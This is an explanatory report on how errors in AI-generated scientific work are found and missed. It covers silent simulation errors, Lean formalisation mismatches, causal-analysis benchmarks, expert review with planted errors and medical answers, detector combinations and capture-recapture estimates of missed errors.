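Failing a test doesn't prove that code is wrong either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the collection, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the failures Mehta counted may be correct patches.

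### Code that runs and gives the wrong result

Scientific code often has no tests with known answers, so users may rely on whether it runs and whether the result looks reasonable. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, studied what this misses. They built a system in which language models set up and run simulations of atoms, and sorted its errors by their effects:

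- A loud error crashes the simulation or gives an obviously impossible result.
- A silent error gives a plausible but wrong result.
- A benign error hardly affects the result.

For example, a user might ask for a simulation that advances in steps of 2 femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second). Steps of 1 femtosecond would only make the simulation slower. Steps of 3 would distort the physics without warning, and steps of 10 would crash the program.

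One task was to write a script that measures how far lithium ions move in a battery liquid. In the simplest setup, GPT-5-mini could search the simulation program's manual. All its scripts passed the syntax check, but only 1% were correct. Human experts examined five runs and found silent errors in all of them. Every failed script used an option that subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms instead of the whole system's. Another script would almost always have repeated the mistake. When GPT-5 marked the relevant passages in the manual, the share of correct scripts rose to 66%.

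Park and colleagues also ran a complete workflow 30 times, with GPT-5 directing it and other models reviewing each step. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. None had loud errors, so a user watching only for crashes and absurd values would have missed all four silent errors. In a separate test without the reviewers, 17.8% of the runs that reached the final stage failed that stage but reported a value within a factor of two of the reference. Adding the reviewers cut this to 7.5%.

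Models can miss even obvious signs of failure. *PRBench* (2026), which tests models on reproducing physics papers, describes a script that ran to completion and produced zero output. In such cases the models typically accepted the output as valid.

### What a proof checker certifies

A test tries some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a person or model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions used. *Lean Atlas* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that the statement expresses the intended mathematics.

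*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such mismatches into 28 categories. One comes from subtraction. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when it treats both as natural numbers. The claim that subtracting one natural number from another never gives a negative result is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean would accept a proof of its direct translation.

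Leaving out a condition can make the formal version of a true theorem false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval with its endpoints, attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes it false because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading translation system's formal statements differed in meaning from the originals.

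Wang and colleagues trained a model called FormalRx-8B to find these mismatches. To create the training examples, they used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter correct formal statements and kept only the altered versions that Lean still accepted as well-formed. On similar test examples, FormalRx-8B scored an F1 of 0.88, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That score is less impressive than it looks because about three-quarters of the test statements seem to have been mismatched, so a program that flagged every statement would score 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or 0.86. On ConsistencyCheck, where the mismatches arose naturally, FormalRx-8B scored 0.60 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.74. About a third of those statements were mismatched, so flagging everything would score 0.50. Lean can check the proof with certainty, but a model's judgement that the formal statement matches the original wording is much less reliable.

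Software has the same problem. To prove that a program is correct, someone must first write a formal specification of what it should do. A specification might require a program to return a percentage between 0 and 100 but leave out how the percentage relates to the data. A program that always returned 5 could then be proved correct.

Ma and colleagues found that giving Claude Opus 4.8 a correct specification raised the share of software issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. Specifications that Claude wrote itself brought no improvement. Their most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour. The team reports that 56% of these specifications passed an audit, but its breakdown suggests a lower figure, because 51% of those from successful attempts failed, as did 92% of those from unsuccessful ones.

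For a causal claim, a proof can show that a formula gives the true effect if certain assumptions hold, but not that those assumptions hold for a particular group of nurses.

### Reanalysing a study's data

If a study's data are available, a model can reanalyse them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do this five times for each of 180 published studies. It produced a usable result for 169. For 80% of these, most of the five runs reached the same conclusion as the original study.

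The size of the effect was harder to recover. The team measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The model's average d was within 0.05 of the original for 24% of studies and within 0.20 for 50%. A mismatch does not show that the original was wrong, partly because for some studies the original data were unavailable, so the model analysed data from a later replication.

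Human analysts had reanalysed 82 of the studies and agreed with the original conclusion in 83% of cases, compared with 95% for the model. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that the humans may have chosen their own methods, while the model had the original paper and may have followed it more closely. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model is the better analyst.

Different reasonable choices about how to analyze the same data can lead to different results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave models the same data and hypothesis, and found that changing the model or the persona in its prompt shifted the results, even among analyses that a judge had approved. A new analysis that matches a claimed result therefore shows that the data give a similar result under at least one set of choices.

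Apparent disagreements need checking as well. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reproduced 579 findings, then tried alternative analyses and flagged 55 of the findings as strongly affected. Experts reviewed ten of these flags and concluded that nine did not show that a defensible alternative analysis would change the result in an important way. The tenth needed further review.

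### How smoking could explain the difference in strokes

A perfect reanalysis of the nurses study would still find 5% fewer strokes among coffee drinkers. The difference could come from a confounder, which is something that affects both who drinks coffee and who has a stroke. Suppose that smoking doubles the risk of stroke, that coffee has no effect on it, and that fewer of the coffee drinkers smoke:

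| | Coffee drinkers | Strokes | Other nurses | Strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 1,600 | 40 (2.5%) | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) |
| Non-smokers | 4,400 | 55 (1.25%) | 4,000 | 50 (1.25%) |
| All | 6,000 | 95 (1.58%) | 6,000 | 100 (1.67%) |

The bottom row makes coffee look protective. Stratifying, which means comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, removes the difference completely. (With so few strokes, a gap of five could also easily be due to chance, which this example ignores.)

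To get one adjusted rate for each group, we can weight the rates by the share of smokers among all 12,000 nurses, which is 30%. For coffee drinkers and other nurses alike, this gives

0.3 × 2.5% + 0.7 × 1.25% = 1.625%.

This only works because the researchers recorded who smoked.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide a real effect. If coffee prevented strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only nurses with the same blood pressure would hide some or all of the benefit. Smoking and blood pressure would both be columns in the same table, but deciding which to adjust for takes knowledge of the subject.

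### Trials, negative controls and sensitivity analysis

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to drink coffee or avoid it, which on average balances the groups even on traits that nobody measured. If the stroke rates then differ by more than chance can explain, coffee is the likely cause. The result can still mislead if many people drop out for reasons related to their health.

Models can also make mistakes in designing experiments. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) lets models run their own simulated experiments to find out what causes what. Of the errors it could attribute to a stage, it traced 94.4% to experimental design in the simpler setting and 84.5% in the harder one.

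When a trial is impossible, a negative control can reveal some confounding. This is an outcome that has the same confounders but that the treatment should not affect. Lung cancer could serve here, assuming coffee does not affect it. If coffee drinkers still have less lung cancer after the researchers adjust for smoking, the adjustment probably missed something, such as how heavily people smoke. If there is no difference, such an omission is less likely, but a confounder that affects strokes but not lung cancer could remain.

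Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. If coffee has no effect, a confounder that multiplies the risk of stroke by r would produce this ratio between the two groups' stroke rates:

ratio = (1 + (r − 1)p₁) / (1 + (r − 1)p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of coffee drinkers with the confounder and p₀ is the share of other nurses with it. For smoking in the example, r = 2, p₁ = 0.267 and p₀ = 0.333, so the formula gives 0.95, which matches the ratio in the data. Smoking could explain a 15% reduction only if just 13% of coffee drinkers smoked, compared with 33% of other nurses. A larger effect is therefore harder to attribute to a confounder, but the formula cannot show whether such a confounder exists.

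Other study designs rely on assumptions instead of random assignment. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) sets out these assumptions. Suppose one hospital introduces free coffee and another does not, and researchers compare how much the stroke rate changes in each. They have to assume that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the coffee. Data from earlier years can make this assumption more or less believable, but no dataset records what would have happened in the first hospital without the free coffee.

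Data can also fail to settle questions that are not about cause. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) gave a system of AI agents observations of exploding stars and asked it to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. The data cannot determine this without a separate measurement of distance, because different assumptions about the stars' true brightness fit the observations equally well. A reliable answer would have included this limitation instead of a confident estimate.

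### How well do models handle causal data?

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested whether models avoid common statistical mistakes. The title refers to the fact that ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. The test has 75 questions and 75 simulated datasets, so the researchers know the true effects. It covers six kinds of pitfall:

- confounding and biased selection of cases;
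- confusing observations with experiments;
- predicting what would have happened otherwise;
- effects that work through an intermediate step;
- finding the direction of cause and effect;
- applying a result to a different population or time.

The easiest questions name the confounder and ask for an adjustment. The hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models answered in two ways, either directly from the raw data or by writing code to analyse the data and then interpreting the results. GPT-4o graded the answers against a detailed marking scheme. On 150 answers that three statistics students also marked, GPT-4o's scores differed from theirs by an average of 11% of the maximum mark. The table shows the percentage of available marks that seven of the models earned.

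| Model | All pitfalls, direct | All pitfalls, with code | Confounding and selection, direct | Confounding and selection, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 43 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32 | 36 | 26 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 29 | 19 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 37 | 17 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 32 | 20 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 17 | 5 |

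Running code helped the stronger models most with confounding and selection, where the right calculation can remove a misleading association. With code, o4-mini scored lower on three of the six kinds of pitfall, although a caption in the paper describes gains on every task. Some small models did worse overall because their code often failed.

Hints also affected the scores. With code, o4-mini scored 57% on the easiest questions and 33% on the hardest, which are closer to what an ordinary user would ask.

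In a separate example, Du and colleagues changed only the name of a drink in the data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that "HealthPlus" was beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. All three were therefore right in two of the four cases.

Newer models do better, but choosing the right analysis remains difficult. Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 on 174 causal questions with real datasets and let it run code. It chose the right general method for 81% of them, but got every detail of the research design right for only 38%. In 24 cases, it treated an observational study as a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

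The 38% figure reflects strict scoring, which marked down 28 cases where the model chose the right method but gave the wrong technical name for the kind of effect it was estimating. Counting all of these as correct would raise the score to at most 54%. But 83% of the estimates fell inside the reference answer's confidence interval, so checking only the final number would have missed many faults in the design.

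*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) also tested whether models recognise when the data cannot answer a question. In one example, farmers are more likely to irrigate where the soil drains well. Good drainage also reduces erosion, but the dataset does not record drainage, so adjusting for the recorded variables cannot separate its effect on erosion from that of irrigation.

GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to abstain. It got 96% of them right on a test modelled on real research and 90% on a harder one. But some models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could determine an effect when they could not.

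These tests describe which variables affect which, and every model recovered that structure almost perfectly. Someone asking about coffee and strokes would have to list the possible causes, and the data could not show whether the list was complete.

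## How reliably do experts find errors?

An epidemiologist reading the nurses study may think of a confounder missing from the data. Specialists also notice misunderstood principles and omitted conditions that a search for sources may not reveal. But they miss many errors, including some that anyone could find by searching a library catalogue.

### What specialists notice

Martin-Boyle and colleagues' list of 20 error patterns came from scientists reading answers about their own papers. Two researchers, one in aircraft noise and one in testing materials for hidden damage, wrote questions about nine papers they had published. A system built on Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, searched the papers and wrote the answers. The two scientists and the system's developer then labelled the problems they saw. Of the 49 different labels, the scientists and the developer shared 20, only the scientists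 used 15, and only the developer used 14. The whole team, including a third scientist, merged these into the final patterns over three two-hour meetings.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the list with ten more scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each had 10 to 45 years of research experience and wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. Their comments fell into the same seven categories, with a few new patterns within them.

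Some of the errors in the two rounds required knowledge of the field to recognise:

- **A misread principle.** Asked what a diffractive optic is, the system answered that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real processes, but the device works by diffraction, which the answer left out.
- **Conflated concepts.** In a question about "BVI noise", the system took BVI to mean "boundary value problem" instead of "blade-vortex interaction", which is a source of helicopter noise. It then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, in an explanation that was consistent with its mistake.
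- **A missing qualification.** The system correctly named four measurements that engineers had made of a microphone, but omitted the conditions, such as the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration. The scientists considered the answer misleading without them.

The microphone answer could pass a check of each claim against the paper, because all four measurements are there. An answer to the wrong question could also pass. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it did not answer the question.

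Huang and colleagues, who built the DeepFact verifier, give a similar example from a generated report about language learning. The report claimed that positive emotions such as hope correlated with higher engagement (0.798), while negative emotions reduced participation. An expert found the 0.798 figure in the study, but the study had treated emotions as a single measure and had not separated positive from negative ones. Someone who searched only for the number would have missed the error.

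### What they overlook

The ten NASA scientists first commented on the answers without guidance, then went through a list of specific questions based on the 20 patterns. The table shows how many of them reported certain errors at each stage. The second column seems to leave out scientists who had already reported the error.

| Error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
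| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Leaves out references | 2 | 3 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

Everyone noticed when the system misinterpreted their work. Only one person noticed an invented citation detail without being prompted, apparently because the system had got that person's name wrong. With the list, eight people found such details, although the paper's text names only five of them.

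No comparison group read the answers twice without the list, so a second reading may explain part of the increase. But the second reading found few new errors of most other kinds, which suggests that the increase came from being asked about citations. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since few reviewers know a source as well as the person who wrote it.

### Planted errors in research reports

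Huang and colleagues measured how much specialists miss by hiding sentences with known answers among the ones they judged. The specialists were PhD students who had published in their fields, and each wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI systems wrote reports on these questions, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so probably only five students took part.

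The students judged a selection of about 40 sentences per report, weighted towards important sentences and ones that an automatic checker had flagged. The test set's 621 sentences included the 120 planted errors and 23 sentences that the researchers had confirmed were true, so 143 had known answers.

The researchers planted each error by altering a real sentence, following a list of mistakes they had seen in generated reports, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, and overgeneralising. One original sentence said that persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in 245 users of the language app Duolingo. The altered version called it the primary factor and said that motivation and age had little influence. Another alteration changed "one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300.

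Working alone, the students correctly judged 87 of the 143 known-answer sentences (60.8%). They had reported high confidence in their judgements, and they knew they had to pass hidden tests in the task to receive full pay.

The published figures do not separate planted errors from true sentences, so they give only a range for how many errors the students caught. The students caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%) if they approved all 23 true sentences, and 87 (73%) if they wrongly rejected all 23. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the errors, even though they had published on these subjects.

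### Auditing an agent's verdicts

The students then checked an AI agent's judgments of the same sentences and its reasons for them, in a procedure that Huang and colleagues call Audit-then-Score. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, the student compared the arguments and decided whether to change the label. The researchers told the students that either a student or the agent could be wrong, but not how good the agent was.

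They repeated this with two stronger agents:

| Round | Agent | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time | Known answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round. The whole collection, which includes another 323 sentences from computer science reports, took more than 400 hours of expert work to build, or about 25 minutes for each of its 944 sentences.

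The next table shows who corrected or misled whom. The final accuracy it reports is 80.4%, so it appears to describe only the first audit. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Share | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0% | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
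| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0% | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the agent was right, and they kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong. As a result, they were more accurate after the audit than they had been alone, and more accurate than the agent, which was right on 104 of the 143 sentences (73%).

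The audit corrected none of the verdicts on the 16 sentences that the expert and the agent had both judged wrongly, largely because the expert is asked to reconsider only when the agent disagrees. A later agent could still prompt the expert to reconsider some of these by reaching a different verdict.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the agents. Huang and colleagues had no control group of experts who rechecked their own work without an agent, and a second look alone might have corrected some mistakes. The students also worked with the stronger agents last, when they already knew the reports and the evidence.

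Auditing every disagreement may not be necessary. In a simulation using the recorded decisions, auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, close to the 90.9% from auditing all of them. Auditing a quarter gave 76.2%.

### What planted errors leave out

The known answers seem sound. A month later, the researchers showed the students how they had made the test sentences, and the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts.

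But 84% of the known-answer sentences were false, compared with 27% of the others in the test set. Someone who called every known-answer sentence unsupported would have scored 84%, better than the experts did alone or after the first audit. The same strategy would have scored 27% on the other sentences. The experts' scores of 60.8% and 90.9% therefore don't show how accurate they would be on ordinary reports.

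Planted errors also tend to be local. The researchers planted errors by changing a name, number or qualifier because it takes little specialist knowledge to confirm that such a change has made a sentence wrong. It is much harder to plant an error that runs through a whole report, such as an argument that leaves out ten unfavourable studies. The test therefore doesn't show whether experts are better or worse at noticing that kind of error than a swapped citation.

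Huang and colleagues' impressions from a trial run on their own field, which they did not measure, suggest that the choice of expert matters too. Researchers checked more slowly and less accurately when they moved even slightly outside their specialty, for example from training language models to connecting them to search. A second reviewer from a neighbouring field often deferred to the first, so their agreement did not make them more likely to be right. Senior researchers sometimes paid less attention to fine details than PhD students did.

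### Errors in medical answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how many errors reviewers miss in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The questions were about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children, and some covered practical matters such as the cost of care. A few prompts contained a deliberate factual error, but the researchers did not edit the answers.

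The first reviewers were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then examined it section by section. For 1,339 of the 1,741 sections with claims, all of a section's reviewers agreed on whether it contained an error. They agreed that there was an error in only six of those sections.

Cecil and Freedman also asked GPT-5 to look for errors. They collected 834 sections, and in nearly all of them the reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. Two kinds of adjudicator judged each section: medical experts, who relied on their training and judgement, and fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence. For each kind of adjudicator, the table shows what share of the confirmed errors the first reviewers and GPT-5 had found.

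| Who was looking | Errors confirmed by medical experts | Errors confirmed by fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One first reviewer, on average | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

The medical professionals among the first reviewers also missed most of the errors. Many of these errors were important. The medical experts saw a major error in 35% of their initial judgements.

GPT-5's figures overstate how well it finds errors, because its own suggestions helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. An error that GPT-5 and all the first reviewers missed normally did not reach an adjudicator. Even so, GPT-5 missed 173 of the 703 sections in which medical experts confirmed an error, so it could not replace the human reviewers.

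Some of the first reviewers' misses also reflect their instructions, which did not require them to verify references and did not count missing information as an error. The adjudicators sometimes accepted faulty references and missing information as errors, so a reviewer who followed the instructions could appear to have missed something that was outside the task.

The two kinds of adjudicator often disagreed. Medical experts found an error in 84% of the 834 sections and fact-checkers in 75%. They reached the same verdict on 73%, but we would expect about 67% agreement by chance because both groups found errors in most sections. Two medical experts who judged the same section agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67%. In 12% of their initial judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research before deciding.

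Errors that reviewers miss can also make a good detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman scored GPT-5 using only the sections on which the first reviewers agreed, 2% of its flags counted as correct. When they added the adjudicated sections, 90% did.

MedExpert, an older collection of expert-labelled medical answers, had similar gaps. GPT-5 flagged some sections that the original experts had not marked as wrong, and new medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of these. Some of the errors were minor or outside MedExpert's intended scope, but others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after a test during pregnancy.

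### Specific questions and rubrics

Reviewers can miss errors because they judge an answer as a whole. In Cecil and Freedman's study, most of the longer answers with the highest possible overall rating had an error in at least one section. Checking an answer in parts is therefore a sensible precaution, although the first reviewers did this too and still missed most of the errors.

A rubric makes the questions more specific. It is a list of criteria, often with points attached, that professionals write in advance so that other people or a model can apply it. For a question about whether coffee prevents strokes, an epidemiologist might write:

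| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports that coffee drinkers in the study had 5% fewer strokes | 2 |
| Explains that the researchers only observed the nurses | 3 |
| Says that the nurses were between 30 and 55 | 2 |
| Recommends coffee to people the study did not cover | −3 |

The original coffee passage would score −3 out of a possible 7. Correcting the figure to 5% would raise it only to −1, because the causal claim and the advice would remain. A rubric helps with the errors its author expected, but the epidemiologist did not think to include a criterion about citations, so deleting Marsh and Oduya (2021) would not change the score.

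Rubrics can also be general enough to use on any answer. One example is the 2026 list that the NASA scientists used. Another is the form in Cecil and Freedman's study, which had reviewers consider whether each section was factually correct, how certain it sounded, and whether it conveyed the right level of risk and urgency. The reviewers' low detection rate suggests that such broad headings are not enough. The NASA list covered specific possible errors, such as wrong citation details, but neither study compared reviewers who had a rubric with similar reviewers who did not.

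### Written reasons

Other people can check a reviewer's judgment more easily if the reviewer gives a reason. For example, a reviewer could write "The study only observed nurses, so smoking could explain the difference" beside "coffee prevents strokes", instead of just "wrong".

Huang and colleagues used recorded reasons to help work out why their verifier disagreed with older expert labels. The SciFact dataset records the sentences behind each label, and in 12 of the 29 disagreements those sentences did not support the label. Another dataset, ExpertQA, has no such record for each claim. Experts rechecked 30 disputed claims without seeing either verdict and sided with the verifier on 28, but the missing reasons made these disputes hard to settle conclusively.

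Reasons can also persuade people of something false. The medical adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study sometimes saw no error at first, then changed their minds after reading a comment from a reviewer or GPT-5. Some of those comments probably pointed out real errors, but the researchers warn that a convincing wrong comment could have the same effect. Neither team tested whether requiring written reasons makes experts more accurate.

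### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

Both teams had experts make an initial judgement before seeing anyone else's. This lets the teams measure what the experts found on their own, and it may protect the experts from being influenced too early.

The best evidence for such influence comes from people answering questions rather than experts checking texts. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for it or just saw it on the screen. People with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

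Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the AI's advice less and decline to answer more often, though they still declined much less often than people who had no AI. This supports hiding the model's verdict from reviewers at first and letting them answer "I can't tell".

The tone of an answer can also affect trust. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people agreed with wrong chatbot answers more often when the chatbot had a warm tone. Some people always used the available fact-checking tools, while others never did. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn State researchers found people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it was wrong. Giving reviewers a plain list of claims instead of the original conversation might reduce this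 effect, but these studies did not test that on experts.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cecil and Freedman tested whether the order of judging affects how many errors experts find, which would have required showing the model's verdict first to some experts and last to others. Judging before seeing the verdict is also time-consuming, and took up about two-thirds of the expert time in the DeepFact study.

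## How should checks be combined, and how are missed errors counted?

The DeepFact collection took about 25 minutes of expert work per sentence. At that rate, 1,000 claims would take more than 400 hours, so experts can't check everything. It makes sense to run quick checks on every claim and have experts review the claims those checks handle worst.

### An order for the checks

A workable order is:

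1. Run cheap checks on everything. Ask the question again a few times, look up each cited paper in a catalogue, and recalculate any figure that comes with its data.
2. Compare the factual claims with documents, including those that passed the first step, because a stable error passes a consistency check.
3. Have experts judge the causal and general conclusions, however well they scored, along with a random sample of all the claims that passed.

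In the coffee passage, the first two steps would catch the invented paper and the wrong figure. An epidemiologist would still need to check the claim that "coffee prevents strokes" and the advice to everyone over 60.

The random sample is the step people are most likely to skip, because it means paying experts to read claims that already look fine. But if experts read only flagged claims, they can't estimate how many errors the checks missed, only how many of the flags were right.

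### How many flags are real?

Suppose 5% of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (30%) mark real errors. Running a second check on the flagged claims can remove many of the false alarms. If that check catches 90% of errors, wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first detector's, it would leave about 41 flags, 36 of them real errors. But it could not recover the 10 errors the first detector missed, and it would miss four more. The source check should therefore cover all the factual claims if the budget allows.

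The 10 missed errors make up 1.2% of the 865 passed claims, so experts who read a random 100 of those claims should expect to find about one error. Even if they find none, the error rate could still be about 3%, or 26 errors among the 865. A small sample is therefore enough to reveal a detector that is failing badly, but too small to show that a detector missed almost no errors.

When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate strongly affects what share of a detector's flags are real. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews containing 20 hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews. If no review had more than one hallucination, that is about 252 false alarms, and about 7% of its flags were real. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and flagged 0.3% of the clean reviews, or about three, so roughly 85% of its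 flags were real. Someone who needs to catch every error might still prefer the first detector and have a person or a stronger model check its flags.

### Do combined detectors work better?

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) trained a small classifier on labelled answers to combine several signals into one score. The signals included token probabilities, agreement between samples and a model's own rating of the answer. The best combination beat the best single detector in 30 of 32 pairings of model and dataset, though often only slightly. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

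| Task and model | Best single detector | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.832 | 0.898 |
| Maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.861 | 0.902 |
| Reading comprehension, GPT-4o | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| Code, GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Short factual questions, GPT-4o mini | 0.784 | 0.782 |

Some gains appeared with only 100 labelled answers. They mostly remained when the team trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, where the combination did better in 23 of 28 cases. The combined scores differed from the true chance of being right by less than six percentage points on average. This makes it easier to set a rule such as sending an expert every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right.

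None of these signals uses documents, so they can all miss an error that the model repeats confidently and also rates as true. Chauhan and colleagues did not score stable errors separately.

Combining checks can also make detection worse. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a combination of four detectors scored 0.031 lower than the best single detector on TruthfulQA and 0.062 lower on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on documents. The combination helped only on a third set, where the single detectors already scored at least 0.91. *PARALLAX* suggests that combining weak signals amplified their noise.

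Panels of models used as judges have a similar record. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tried three panels on real user conversations, and none beat the best single model. In Kohli's test of nine judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Better ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

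Using several models in sequence can save money. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) runs its strongest cheap judge first and runs weaker ones only when that judge is uncertain. On three types of error, this matched or slightly beat GPT-6 Sol at 1.2% to 3.3% of the cost. On two others, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on wrong and right answers) was 3.9 and 7.1 points lower. The best settings differed by type of error, and the paper reports results for the settings that scored highest in its own tests, so performance on new data will probably be somewhat lower.

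### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), its use in software began with Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects found by each inspector as one catch.

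If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose two reviewers find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the 30 errors the first reviewer found, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain.

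A version that is less biased for small numbers, the Chapman estimate, gives

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (31 × 25)/19 − 1 ≈ 39.8.

Its standard error here is about 2.8, so the total is probably between 36 and 45, provided that the two reviewers' findings are independent.

They rarely are. If the text also contains ten errors that neither reviewer knows how to recognise, the true total is 50, but the three counts and the estimate stay the same. Errors that are merely harder for both reviewers have a similar effect. If each reviewer finds a share p of the errors, and the correlation between their findings is ρ, the estimate will on average be close to this fraction of the true total:

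p / (p + ρ(1 − p)).

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured this correlation for six AI reviewing systems looking for planted errors in astrophysics papers, and found values between 0.2 and 0.54. If two such systems each found half of 60 errors, the estimated total would be about 50 at a correlation of 0.2 and 39 at 0.54.

Reviewers with different specialties can cause the opposite problem. If one finds mostly fabricated citations and the other mostly causal errors, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Estimating the total for each kind of error separately is therefore safer.

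False alarms also push the estimate up. Ecologists have this problem when they identify animals from genetic samples, because a misread sample looks like a new animal that nobody catches again. If each reviewer in the example had also reported six false alarms, the estimate would be 36 × 30/18 = 60 instead of 40. Someone has to remove the false alarms before calculating the estimate.

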